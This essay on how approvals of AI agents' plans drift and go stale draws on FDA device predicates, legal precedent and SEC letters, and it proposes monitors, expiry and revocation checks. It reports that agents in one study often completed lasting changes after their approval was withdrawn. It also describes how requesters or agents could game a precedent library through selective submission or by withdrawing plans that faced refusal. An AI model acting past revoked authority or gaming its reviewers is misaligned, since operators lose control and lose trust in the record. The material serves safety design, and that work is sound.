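In 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of devices that relied on old predicates, perhaps those more than ten years old, to push manufacturers toward newer predicates. It dropped the focus on age after public comments. An old implant may have a long record of safe use, while a recent predicate is often better for software because it has modern security features.

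The draft guidance of September 2023 instead recommends four practices. A manufacturer should prefer a predicate that

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods
- has performed as safely as expected in use
- has no unresolved safety problems in its design or use
- has had no recall because of its design.

For example, if an infusion pump's batteries have often failed and injured people, the manufacturer of a new pump should look for another predicate. If no better one exists, the manufacturer should explain how the new pump avoids the problem. The FDA also wants manufacturers to describe their choice of predicate in the application's public summary.

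These are sensible checks on the quality of a precedent, and the recall studies support them, but they do much less to limit drift. A manufacturer could follow all four and still choose a predicate device made for a different organ, because none of them measures how far the line of approvals has moved from its first device.

The advice is also nonbinding, and by March 2026 the FDA had still not made it final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the "Under Construction" list, below two higher-priority lists. The FDA aims to act on 80 percent of its drafts within three years after comments close, which for this draft is December 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

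### Requesters choose the cases

Manufacturers decide which devices to submit and which predicates to name. The FDA can reject a comparison, but its review starts from the one the manufacturer prefers. Innolitics' count of how far manufacturers have stretched predicates is useful research, and it also shows prospective clients what the FDA has accepted before.

The same thing happens in courts. *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law* (Parameswaran, 2018) models a court that doesn't know the ideal rule but can learn about it from cases. The court's earlier decisions affect which cases reach it next. Eventually the law settles, because the court no longer has an incentive to make controversial choices. Precedents can therefore stop changing before reviewers have found the right boundary, perhaps because requesters have stopped sending them plans that would test it.

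Some litigants also consider the precedent a case could set when they choose cases. *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* (Parameswaran and Samuel, 2025) presents a model in which clearer law usually benefits defendants, so plaintiffs have a reason to settle or drop a claim even when suing costs them nothing. Defendants who care about the long run may create a test case to force a ruling.

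An engineer who expects to need 50 deletions is in a similar position to those defendants. The engineer has reason to submit the safest one first, with a fresh snapshot and few customer records, and then cite that approval for the rest. The result model limits this tactic, because the first approval doesn't settle riskier plans. The tactic works better if the reviewer gives a broad reason, or if each later request is only slightly weaker than the last. A team that would want a refusal on record can't submit a test case of its own.

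Selection also distorts what reviewers think is normal. Suppose agents draft 100 deletion plans, and a careful reviewer would approve 50 of them. The agents submit only the 40 that most resemble past approvals, and the reviewer approves 36. The library then shows a 90 percent approval rate, and a new reviewer who learns from it will expect to refuse very few plans.

Approvals can drift without anyone intending it. A planner optimized for approval may come to produce plans that resemble approved ones, whether or not they are equally safe.

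### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to compare each plan with the original class as well as with its nearest precedent. The review form could show the wording of the class and two or three clear cases, and reviewers could judge whether the class would cover the plan if no rulings existed. In the line from QuantX to EchoGo Pro, reviewers would have compared a heart test directly with a breast lesion test. But this check can also block sensible growth. If operators want agents to delete standby copies, they should rewrite the class to allow it and measure later plans against the new wording.

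A limit on chain length is easier to automate, because software can count the links if each record lists the rulings it relied on. But length is a poor measure of drift. A hundred identical nightly deletions form a long chain with no drift, while the chain from breast lesions to heart disease took only two steps. The FDA's abandoned focus on ten-year-old predicates had a similar flaw. A better rule would count only the links where something changed and require a full investigation after two or three of them.

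Random full review can catch changes that no factor or cap describes, and a requester can't avoid it by describing a plan more cleverly. An operator might randomly pick 5 percent of the plans that reviewers would otherwise approve by precedent and have someone investigate them without seeing the earlier rulings. At $20 a review, this adds an average of $1 per plan. If 20 drifted plans arrive in a month, the chance of checking at least one is 64 percent. But on average, 19 drifted plans would go through before the first check, so random review can't be the only protection for deletions that are hard to undo.

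Operators could add targeted reviews for plans whose precedents look suspect. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (2024) develops a policy for device clearance that combines an algorithm with human reviewers and uses the number, age and recall history of a device's predicates, the earlier devices cited to support its clearance. Plans that cite several rulings, or a ruling that a later accident has called into question, would be natural candidates for review.

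Recording refusals makes it harder for a chain of approvals to extend past a plan that a reviewer refused. The FDA's public 510(k) database lists cleared devices, so a manufacturer searching it for a predicate sees only the successful applications. A precedent library should keep refusals, along with plans that an agent withdrew after a reviewer asked questions. Otherwise an agent could withdraw every plan that was about to be refused and leave a record of only approvals.

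A refusal can also reveal a factor missing from the list. If a reviewer had refused step 3 of the chain, the ruling would have contradicted Ruling A, because both plans have p1, p2 and c1. To resolve the conflict, the operator would have to add a factor for data that may suddenly have to serve customers. Step 4 also has that factor, plus c3, and has no favorable factors that step 3 lacks, so the result model would then require the reviewer to refuse it.

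## How rulings go stale and how they are retired

A ruling can become a poor guide even if nobody applies it too broadly. It is stale if a careful reviewer would no longer reach the same answer because something has changed since the ruling was made. Ruling A was sound when an engineer made it in March 2026, but the agent, its tools and the servers around it can all change. Retiring a ruling ends or limits its force as precedent.

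### Five kinds of change

Any of these changes could make Ruling A unsafe to follow, even for a plan with the same recorded factors.

| What changes | Example | Why Ruling A no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A new agent model works for days and starts helper agents | "The same task created the data" (p2) can now cover hundreds of copies, some of them in use by other helpers |
| Its tools | A new snapshot tool keeps snapshots in the same volume as the data | One deletion could destroy both |
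| The environment | The staging server becomes a standby for the live system | Customers could suddenly depend on the copy |
| The known threats | Security staff find that intruders have tricked agents into deleting signs of a break-in | The copy might be evidence |
| The governing rule | The operators redefine "non-production" to exclude copies of customer data | The ruling interprets wording that no longer applies |

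A more capable model can also make an old refusal unnecessary. Suppose a reviewer refused to let model 4.1 delete several copies at once because the model sometimes confused tables with similar names. If the next model checks each table's identifier and no longer makes this mistake, following the refusal only wastes time. But the same upgrade could make Ruling A unsafe, so an operator can't relax every ruling whenever it adopts a better model.

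*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists six kinds of change that can put an agent's permission out of date. Most resemble those in the table, but one requires no change to the agent. An agent that moves from testing code to publishing it keeps the same model, memory and tools, yet its next action has larger consequences. Similarly, deleting the bookings copy is harmless on an ordinary day but not during a release, when engineers might need it to undo a failed update.

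Software can detect some changes, such as a new version number or a snapshot in the wrong place. It can't easily detect a new threat or a change in what the operators want, so people have to report those.

### How fast agents change

Replacing one model with another can greatly change what an agent is able to do. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gave five models two bug-fixing tasks, with two attempts at each. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, published no fix in its four ordinary attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all of theirs. Much of this gap may come from the models' size, not their age. Still, replacing the small model with one of those three would give an operator an agent that could finish jobs the old one couldn't, including harmful ones.

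This comparison doesn't show how many rulings a new model makes outdated. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured that either, though they propose experiments that would. The available figures on how precedents age come from courts.

### How legal precedents lose value

Landes and Posner's *Legal Precedent* (1976) treats past decisions as a stock of capital that loses value over time, as machinery does. A decision about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons becomes less useful once people drive cars. A new statute can destroy the value of decisions about the old one.

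To estimate the loss, they recorded the age of the citations in 658 federal appeals court decisions from 1974 and 1975. Half of the citations to Supreme Court decisions were less than 9.8 years old, and half of those to other courts' decisions were less than 4.3 years old. Recent decisions get more citations partly because courts now issue more of them. Landes and Posner therefore divided the number of citations to each past year (*C*) by the number of opinions that courts had written in that year (*I*). They assumed that

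*C*/*I* is proportional to exp(−*δt*),

where *t* is the age of the decisions and *δ* is the yearly rate of loss.

Most of their estimates of *δ* were between 2 and 7 percent. For decisions of courts other than the Supreme Court, the overall rate was about 4 percent, but it was 12 percent in labor law and 33 percent in civil rights. Civil rights law was changing fast, and its number of new precedents was growing more than three times as quickly as in the appeals courts overall. Some estimates for single fields come from very few cases.

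Landes and Posner also expected narrow precedents to lose value sooner. A ruling that railroads must post flagmen at certain crossings should become outdated sooner than a broad principle of liability. Supreme Court decisions, which they took to be more general, lost value more slowly in 13 of 16 comparisons, but this is a rather indirect test of the idea.

The risk that a ruling will go stale is a reason to keep rulings on AI plans narrow. If a ruling covers only one table on one server, it will stop matching new plans when the server is shut down and will do no harm after that. But a ruling that covers "anything an agent has made for itself" will keep matching plans long after the reasons for it have stopped applying.

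A later study, Black and Spriggs's *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (2013), found a faster decline. Between a Supreme Court decision's first year and its twentieth, citations to it fall by about 81 percent in the Court itself and 85 percent in the appeals courts. At a steady rate, that would be 8 to 10 percent a year. In a review for Jotwell, Lee Epstein notes that the study covered all 6,299 decisions from the 1946 to 2004 terms and that much of the decline came early. Ideology made almost no difference to the rate, and it didn't matter much whether a decision concerned the Constitution or a statute. Decisions that the Court had interpreted often lasted somewhat longer, but that advantage mostly disappeared after about a decade.

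Citations are an imperfect measure of whether a precedent still holds. As Landes and Posner point out, a decision might settle a question so clearly that nobody goes to court over it again or cites it. A refusal that every agent has learned to respect would also look unused.

### What a steady rate would do to a library

Suppose that 8 percent of the rulings that still hold go out of date each quarter. This invented rate works out to about 28 percent a year, close to the civil rights figure. After two years, 0.92⁸, or about 51 percent, of the rulings would still hold.

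Legal citation data gives some support for constant decay. Chang and Miller, in *Things Fall Apart*, found that citations to state supreme court decisions fall by roughly the same proportion each year. If reviewers file 100 rulings a quarter and never retire any, the library develops as follows.

| Time since the start | Rulings on file | Still sound | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 400 | 355 | 11% |
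| 2 years | 800 | 608 | 24% |
| 5 years | 2,000 | 1,014 | 49% |

The number of sound rulings can never exceed 1,250, because at that size the library loses 100 rulings a quarter, as many as it gains. Real losses would be less regular. The library might lose no rulings for months, and then a new model or a redesigned backup system could make a third of them stale in a day.

### Six ways to retire a ruling

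| Method | Trigger | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | A date passes | Reviewers re-decide rulings that are still sound | Something changes before the date |
| Binding to versions | A listed model or tool changes | Harmless updates end good rulings | The change is not on the list |
| Suspension | A stated premise stops being true | Engineers have to build and maintain checks | Nobody wrote down the premise that mattered |
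| Sampled re-decision | A random draw | A full review of each ruling in the sample | Most stale rulings escape the draw |
| Overruling | Someone with authority rejects the ruling | Senior people's time | Later reviewers don't hear about it |
| Replacement by a rule | Operators adopt new wording | Drafting the rule and sorting the old rulings | Nobody knows which old rulings survive |

These methods retire rulings that have lost their force. Deleting redundant rulings is a separate task, because they may be perfectly sound.

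### Expiry dates

Expiry is the easiest method to automate. The right period depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier example, following a ruling without a review makes sense only while the chance of error is below 0.1 percent for approvals and 20 percent for refusals. If 8 percent of rulings go stale each quarter, approvals need a much shorter expiry period than refusals.

| Ruling | Tolerable chance of error | Lifetime |
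|---|---|---|
| Approval of a deletion | 0.1% | About 1 day |
| The same, if a 48-hour delay cuts the cost of a mistake to $200 | 10% | Nearly 4 months |
| Refusal | 20% | 8 months |

The calculation assumes that each ruling was right at first and that every stale one gives the wrong answer, so the lifetimes are probably too short. But an approval that reviewers have to renew every day or even every week saves little work. For irreversible deletions, expiry alone isn't enough, and software also has to check the facts each time.

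A longer period wastes effort in a different way. If rulings expire after a year, 72 percent are still sound on the last day, and reviewers may start renewing them all without checking them.

Regulators also use expiry dates. The SEC's *Modified or Withdrawn Staff Statements* (2025), a register kept by its investment management staff, shows that a June 2016 letter to the fund manager Fidelity about auditors' independence expired in December 2017. The staff issued another letter in September 2017, before the first expired, and withdrew it in October 2019 after an SEC rulemaking on the same subject. The expiry date forced the staff to revisit the problem, but letters were still needed until the SEC made a new rule.

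In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose, but have not tested, a design in which an agent's live permissions expire. An agent would hold very little authority by default and lease more when a task required it, losing the extra authority when the lease ended. If an agent kept needing the same lease, its owner could consider making that authority permanent. Likewise, if reviewers have renewed Ruling A five times after proper reviews, the operators should probably rewrite the class.

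### Binding a ruling to versions

An operator could retire Ruling A as soon as any version number in its record changed. That would catch the new snapshot tool in the first table, but it would also retire the ruling after a spelling correction in the deletion tool's help page.

Zhang and Zhang describe this trade-off for permissions in general. Binding a permission to the agent's exact state catches every change but rejects many harmless ones. Binding it to a list of tools misses changes in the agent's instructions, helpers, safeguards or stage of work. Even an unchanged tool can call a remote service that now works differently. For instance, a cloud provider could move its customers' snapshots without any change to the version numbers in Ruling A's record.

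One suggestion is to set two separate limits when someone grants a permission. The first is a list of changes that leave the permission in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the next action would be harmless. The second is a ceiling on the effects the agent may cause, and only a new grant from the user can raise it.

For Ruling A, the list might include minor updates to the deletion tool but not a new model or the ability to start helper agents. The ceiling might be "copies the agent made on this staging server". After 200 clean deletions, the operators could let the agent delete larger copies on that server, but no record of success could qualify it to delete anything on another server. An agent can often influence the evidence of its own success, so that evidence shouldn't raise the ceiling.

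Zhang and Zhang prove that this ceiling holds under certain conditions. Let *B* be the effects under the ceiling and *P* the effects that the agent currently has permission to cause. Before each action, a monitor works out which effects the action requests, *Req*, and allows it only if they are all in *P*. If the real effects, *Eff*, never go beyond the requested ones, then

*Eff* ⊆ *Req* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*.

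The monitor must also see every relevant action and be beyond the agent's control. In practice, the hardest condition to meet is probably *Eff* ⊆ *Req*, because it requires knowing what a tool will do. PocketOS's agent requested the deletion of one staging volume, but the deletion also removed production data and its backups. The proof also doesn't show that a changed agent is still fit to hold the permission. That depends on choosing a good list of changes the permission can survive.

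### Suspending a ruling when a premise fails

A more selective method is to monitor the facts the ruling depends on. Ruling A requires a snapshot on separate storage and a copy with no other users. If a monitor detects that the snapshot system has failed, it can suspend the ruling and restore it after the repair. Updates that don't change these facts don't affect the ruling.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) develops this idea into a general design. The design links each permission to the evidence that supports it, and each piece of evidence to the conditions in which it applies. When something changes, software re-examines only the permissions that depend on it. For example, an operator might evaluate a trading agent in calm markets and then allow it to trade by itself. If the market becomes turbulent, the evaluation no longer applies,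 even though the agent has not changed. The software could then lower the agent's trading limits or require a person to approve each order.

The design also covers orders that are already waiting. Each approval carries the version number of the agent's authority at the time. If an order is approved under version 41 and the agent's limits then shrink, creating version 42, the software that submits orders rejects the old order, and the agent needs a fresh approval. Shajari tested such rejections, along with how authority narrows and recovers, in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests show that the program can do this in one setting, but they don't show that it would prevent harm elsewhere.

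Suspension fails if nobody recorded the relevant premise. Ruling A's record omits the requirement that the staging server not be a standby, so a monitor built from that record would miss the change. Monitors can also break, so if one can't confirm where the snapshot is, the ruling should be suspended until it can.

### Checking again at the moment of action

A premise can also fail between the check and the deletion. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, in which an approval did not properly cover what the software did. In 12, the approval had been too loosely tied to the action from the start. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change. In one, a user approved a script by name, someone rewrote the script, and the software then ran it. The vendors have fixed all 17 problems.

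Santos-Grueiro's proposed remedy is to check authority in the same indivisible step as the action. The check must find one complete justification whose parts are all current, without combining parts of different justifications. Suppose an engineer approves deleting Monday's copy, and the agent refreshes the copy on Tuesday. A second engineer approves deleting the new version, then withdraws that approval. Software that checks separately whether there is a live approval and whether anyone has ever approved this version will find that both are true, although no live approval covers Tuesday's copy.

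Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice on their own that an approval was no longer valid. In each of 18 tasks, an agent prepared and then made a lasting change, such as updating a support ticket. Partway through, the owner withdrew approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agents' instructions allowed the action only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority.

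| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer attempts because Anthropic's filters blocked some requests. The "no signal" column is partly unfair to the agents, since they couldn't see many of the changes. But even when their ordinary tools could have revealed the change, they often went ahead. A status tool made a big difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the others rarely or only sometimes used it. A plain notice worked much better, but in most of Qwen's 15 failures it came too late because Qwen had sent the final request along with the preparation.

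An operator who retires a ruling should therefore notify every agent using it rather than expect them to look it up. An agent could still ignore the notice and act on the old ruling. When software repeated the check at the moment of action, no unauthorized change went through, though the design guaranteed that result. The program that chooses a valid justification added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

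Santos-Grueiro also used the proof checker Lean to prove that a system of this kind never acts without a valid justification, as long as every action passes through the check and the policy lists every relevant fact. The second condition fails when a ruling depends on a premise that nobody wrote down.

### Deciding old rulings again

Rechecking a sample of past rulings can catch changes that nobody thought to monitor. Each quarter, the operator picks some rulings at random and has a reviewer decide the same plans again under current conditions, without seeing the old outcomes.

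Suppose a library holds 600 rulings, of which 48 are stale. A sample of 60 costs $1,200 to review and would contain about five of the stale rulings on average, leaving 43 in force. Sampling is therefore a poor way to clean up a library, but it is better for estimating how fast rulings go stale, which an operator needs to know to set expiry dates. The estimate is still rough. If five of the 60 rulings are stale, the stale share of the whole library could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 18 percent.

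After a big change such as a new model, it makes more sense to start by reviewing the approvals that agents use most, since a mistake in those would spread fastest. The random sample should still include refusals that nobody has cited for a year. A needless refusal is hard to notice because agents stop proposing the plans it rules out.

### Overruling

Overruling retires a ruling that someone in authority now considers wrong. In the common-law system that Di Florio and colleagues model, a higher court can always overrule a lower one, but a court can overrule itself only if its own decisions don't bind it. The UK Supreme Court can usually overrule itself, but the Court of Appeal can't. If engineers' rulings bind other engineers of the same rank, a colleague who disagrees with Ruling A should take it to someone more senior. A model reviewer could report doubts about the ruling but not overrule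 it.

Their model also treats a contrary decision as an overruling whenever the court has the power to make one, even if the court doesn't say so. This is risky in a library of rulings, because a senior engineer might refuse a plan just like the one in Ruling A without knowing that the ruling exists. The operators would then have to work out whether the engineer meant to change the rule for everyone or had noticed something unusual about that plan. It would be safer to require an entry that names the overruled decision and gives the reason.

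### A new rule and 50 years of letters

A new rule can retire many rulings at once. In December 2020 the SEC adopted a single Marketing Rule to replace its rules on how investment advisers advertise and how they pay people to find clients. By then its staff had been writing letters about the old rules for about 50 years.

The SEC indicated that letters on these subjects would lose their effect, but did not specify which ones. *SEC Releases Information Update to Align Existing Staff Letters* describes the resulting uncertainty over hundreds of staff letters and statements. The staff settled it by publishing a list on October 29, 2021, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Update Regarding Withdrawal and Modification of Staff Letters*. The list had 203 letters. The withdrawals took effect on November 4, 2022, the day by which advisers had to comply with the new rule, according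 to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2022).

The advertising section of the SEC's register has 67 entries, all with that November date. Twenty-five of them are from the 1970s, the earliest from February 1971, and the newest entry is from 2018. Six letters lost only their statements about the advertising rule and otherwise remain in force.

Many of the positions in the old letters became part of the new rule, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Makes Major Change to Ad Rule Compliance* (2021), so withdrawing the letters didn't mean that the staff had been wrong. Similarly, an operator who adds Ruling A's conditions to the authorization class would retire the ruling because the class now covers them. The ruling's entry should say "replaced by a rule" so that nobody takes its retirement as a reason to refuse similar plans.

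Other withdrawals in the register had different causes. The staff wrote three letters in March 2020 in response to the COVID-19 pandemic and, according to the register, withdrew them in November 2022. The letters no longer served a purpose because conditions had changed. The staff also withdrew two statements about crypto assets in May 2025, but no reason is listed in the register.

The SEC warns that the register isn't exhaustive and that a letter missing from it may no longer apply, so lawyers can't conclude from a letter's absence that it is still good. A library of AI rulings should avoid this weakness by giving each record its own status: in force, suspended, partly retired or retired. Each record should also give the date and cause of any change and link to whatever replaced the ruling.

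### When only the policy changes

A ruling can lose its force even when the facts and the text of the rule stay the same. Under SEC rules, a company can't use the ordinary-business ground against a shareholder proposal that raises a significant policy issue. From 2021, SEC staff followed Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14L and asked whether the issue mattered to society broadly. In February 2025 they issued Bulletin 14M and began asking whether it was significant for the particular company.

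A 2023 letter that refused to let a company exclude a proposal was now a much weaker guide, even though neither the wording of Rule 14a-8 nor companies' businesses had suddenly changed. The staff might have decided the other way under the new approach. Bulletin 14L had itself withdrawn three earlier bulletins, so letters from before 2021 became relevant again.

If a new head of security is less willing to let agents delete customer records, no monitor of snapshots, logs or version numbers would detect the change. Somebody has to tell the reviewers and mark the approvals that depended on the old attitude. A change in attitude is also easier to reverse than a change in the facts, which is a good reason to keep retired rulings on file, since a later head of security might want to restore some of them.

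The timing also differed. Advisers had nearly two years between the adoption of the Marketing Rule and the withdrawal of the old letters, but Bulletin 14M arrived in the middle of annual meeting season, when companies had already sent in requests based on the old guidance.

### Plans already under way

When Ruling A ends, an agent may have a deletion waiting in a queue, or an engineer may have scheduled one to run every night. Retiring the ruling in the library won't necessarily stop these deletions. Santos-Grueiro found that two common toolkits for building agents, LangChain and OpenHands, carry out an approved action without reading the approval again.

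Regulators such as the IRS often protect people who relied on a ruling in good faith, and an operator likewise shouldn't blame the engineer for deletions that the ruling covered at the time. But the operator can still block further deletions. If Ruling A ended because snapshots had moved to the same volume as the data, every further deletion would be dangerous.

What happens to running plans should therefore depend on why the ruling was retired. If a premise no longer holds or a threat has appeared, the software should stop the agent before its next irreversible step. If the operators have only adopted tidier wording, the agent can usually finish. Some jobs, such as moving a database between servers, are more dangerous half done than finished, so their plans should include a way to stop safely.

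When operators allow a transition period, they should prevent agents from mixing the old ruling with the new one. During the changeover to the Marketing Rule, advisers could follow all of the new rule or keep to the old ones, but they couldn't combine the two, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Provides Guidance on IAA Marketing Rule*. An agent that could choose between Ruling A and its replacement for each condition might put together a plan that neither would allow.

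In some technical designs, an approval can also keep working briefly after it ends. If one service holds the approvals and another holds the data, the approval service can issue a single-use pass for the exact action. Santos-Grueiro proves that such a pass can stay valid after the approval ends, but only until the pass expires, give or take small differences between the two services' clocks. A pass for a deletion should therefore expire within seconds.

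Telling agents what to do after a refusal also helps. In the bug-fixing tasks, the owner sometimes withdrew permission to publish to the production server without telling the agent. The software refused all 12 attempts by the three strongest models, which then published to a staging server in 11 cases. They had separate permission to do so, and their instructions named it as the alternative. Similarly, an agent could be instructed to keep the copy and notify the engineer if it can no longer rely on Ruling A.

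Retiring a ruling can't undo everything it allowed. Parkinson and colleagues point out that information an agent has read stays in its working memory after the agent loses the right to read it. Revoking permission to read customer records therefore also requires ending the session.

### Rulings that relied on the retired one

Suppose Ruling A was the precedent for three later approvals, and each of those was the precedent for three more. Twelve rulings now depend on Ruling A. Retiring only Ruling A would leave the other twelve in force, and reviewers could keep citing them to reach the same result.

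If each record lists the rulings it relied on, software can find all 12 at once. It shouldn't retire them automatically, because some may be justified without Ruling A. One reviewer may have approved a plan only because it resembled Ruling A, while another cited the ruling but also traced the snapshot and read the access logs, which gives that approval a separate basis.

The reason a ruling was retired narrows the search further. If Ruling A was retired because snapshots had moved, only the approvals that depended on a snapshot (p1) need review. This is Shajari's selective re-examination, applied to rulings instead of permissions. The software should suspend the affected approvals until someone has reviewed them. Refusals can usually stay in force in the meantime, since a mistaken refusal does little harm.

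Two independent rulings may also support the same plan. If one is retired, the other can still authorize the plan, as long as it covers the whole plan without relying on a condition from the first.

### Whether language models notice

A model reviewer that reads old rulings might not realize that a later one has overruled them. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this with 236 pairings of a US Supreme Court decision with the earlier case or cases it had explicitly overruled. The model received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and had to either name every case the decision had overruled, confirm that the decision had overruled a particular case, or reject the impossible claim that the older case had overruled the newer one.

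| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

When a decision overruled several cases, the models often named only one. They also sometimes named a case that the decision only mentioned or that did not appear in it. Asked whether the overruling had happened, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, which would at least prompt a person to check. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times and wrongly answered "false" 55 times. The perfect scores in the last column mean little, because a model could get them by comparing dates.

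GPT-5 had more trouble with older language, naming the overruled cases correctly for 82 percent of decisions since 1954 but only 35 percent of those before 1882. That shouldn't matter much for a library of recent rulings, which are also far shorter than Supreme Court opinions. Newer models would probably do better. However, Zhang and colleagues left out cases that the Court had only limited or distinguished, and partial retirements are likely to be harder for a reviewer to spot.

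An operator can avoid most of this problem by recording each ruling's status in a separate field. The search software can then leave retired rulings out of ordinary results. A reviewer may still need one, perhaps to decide whether an old refusal still makes sense, so the operator should note in its first line that it is retired and why.
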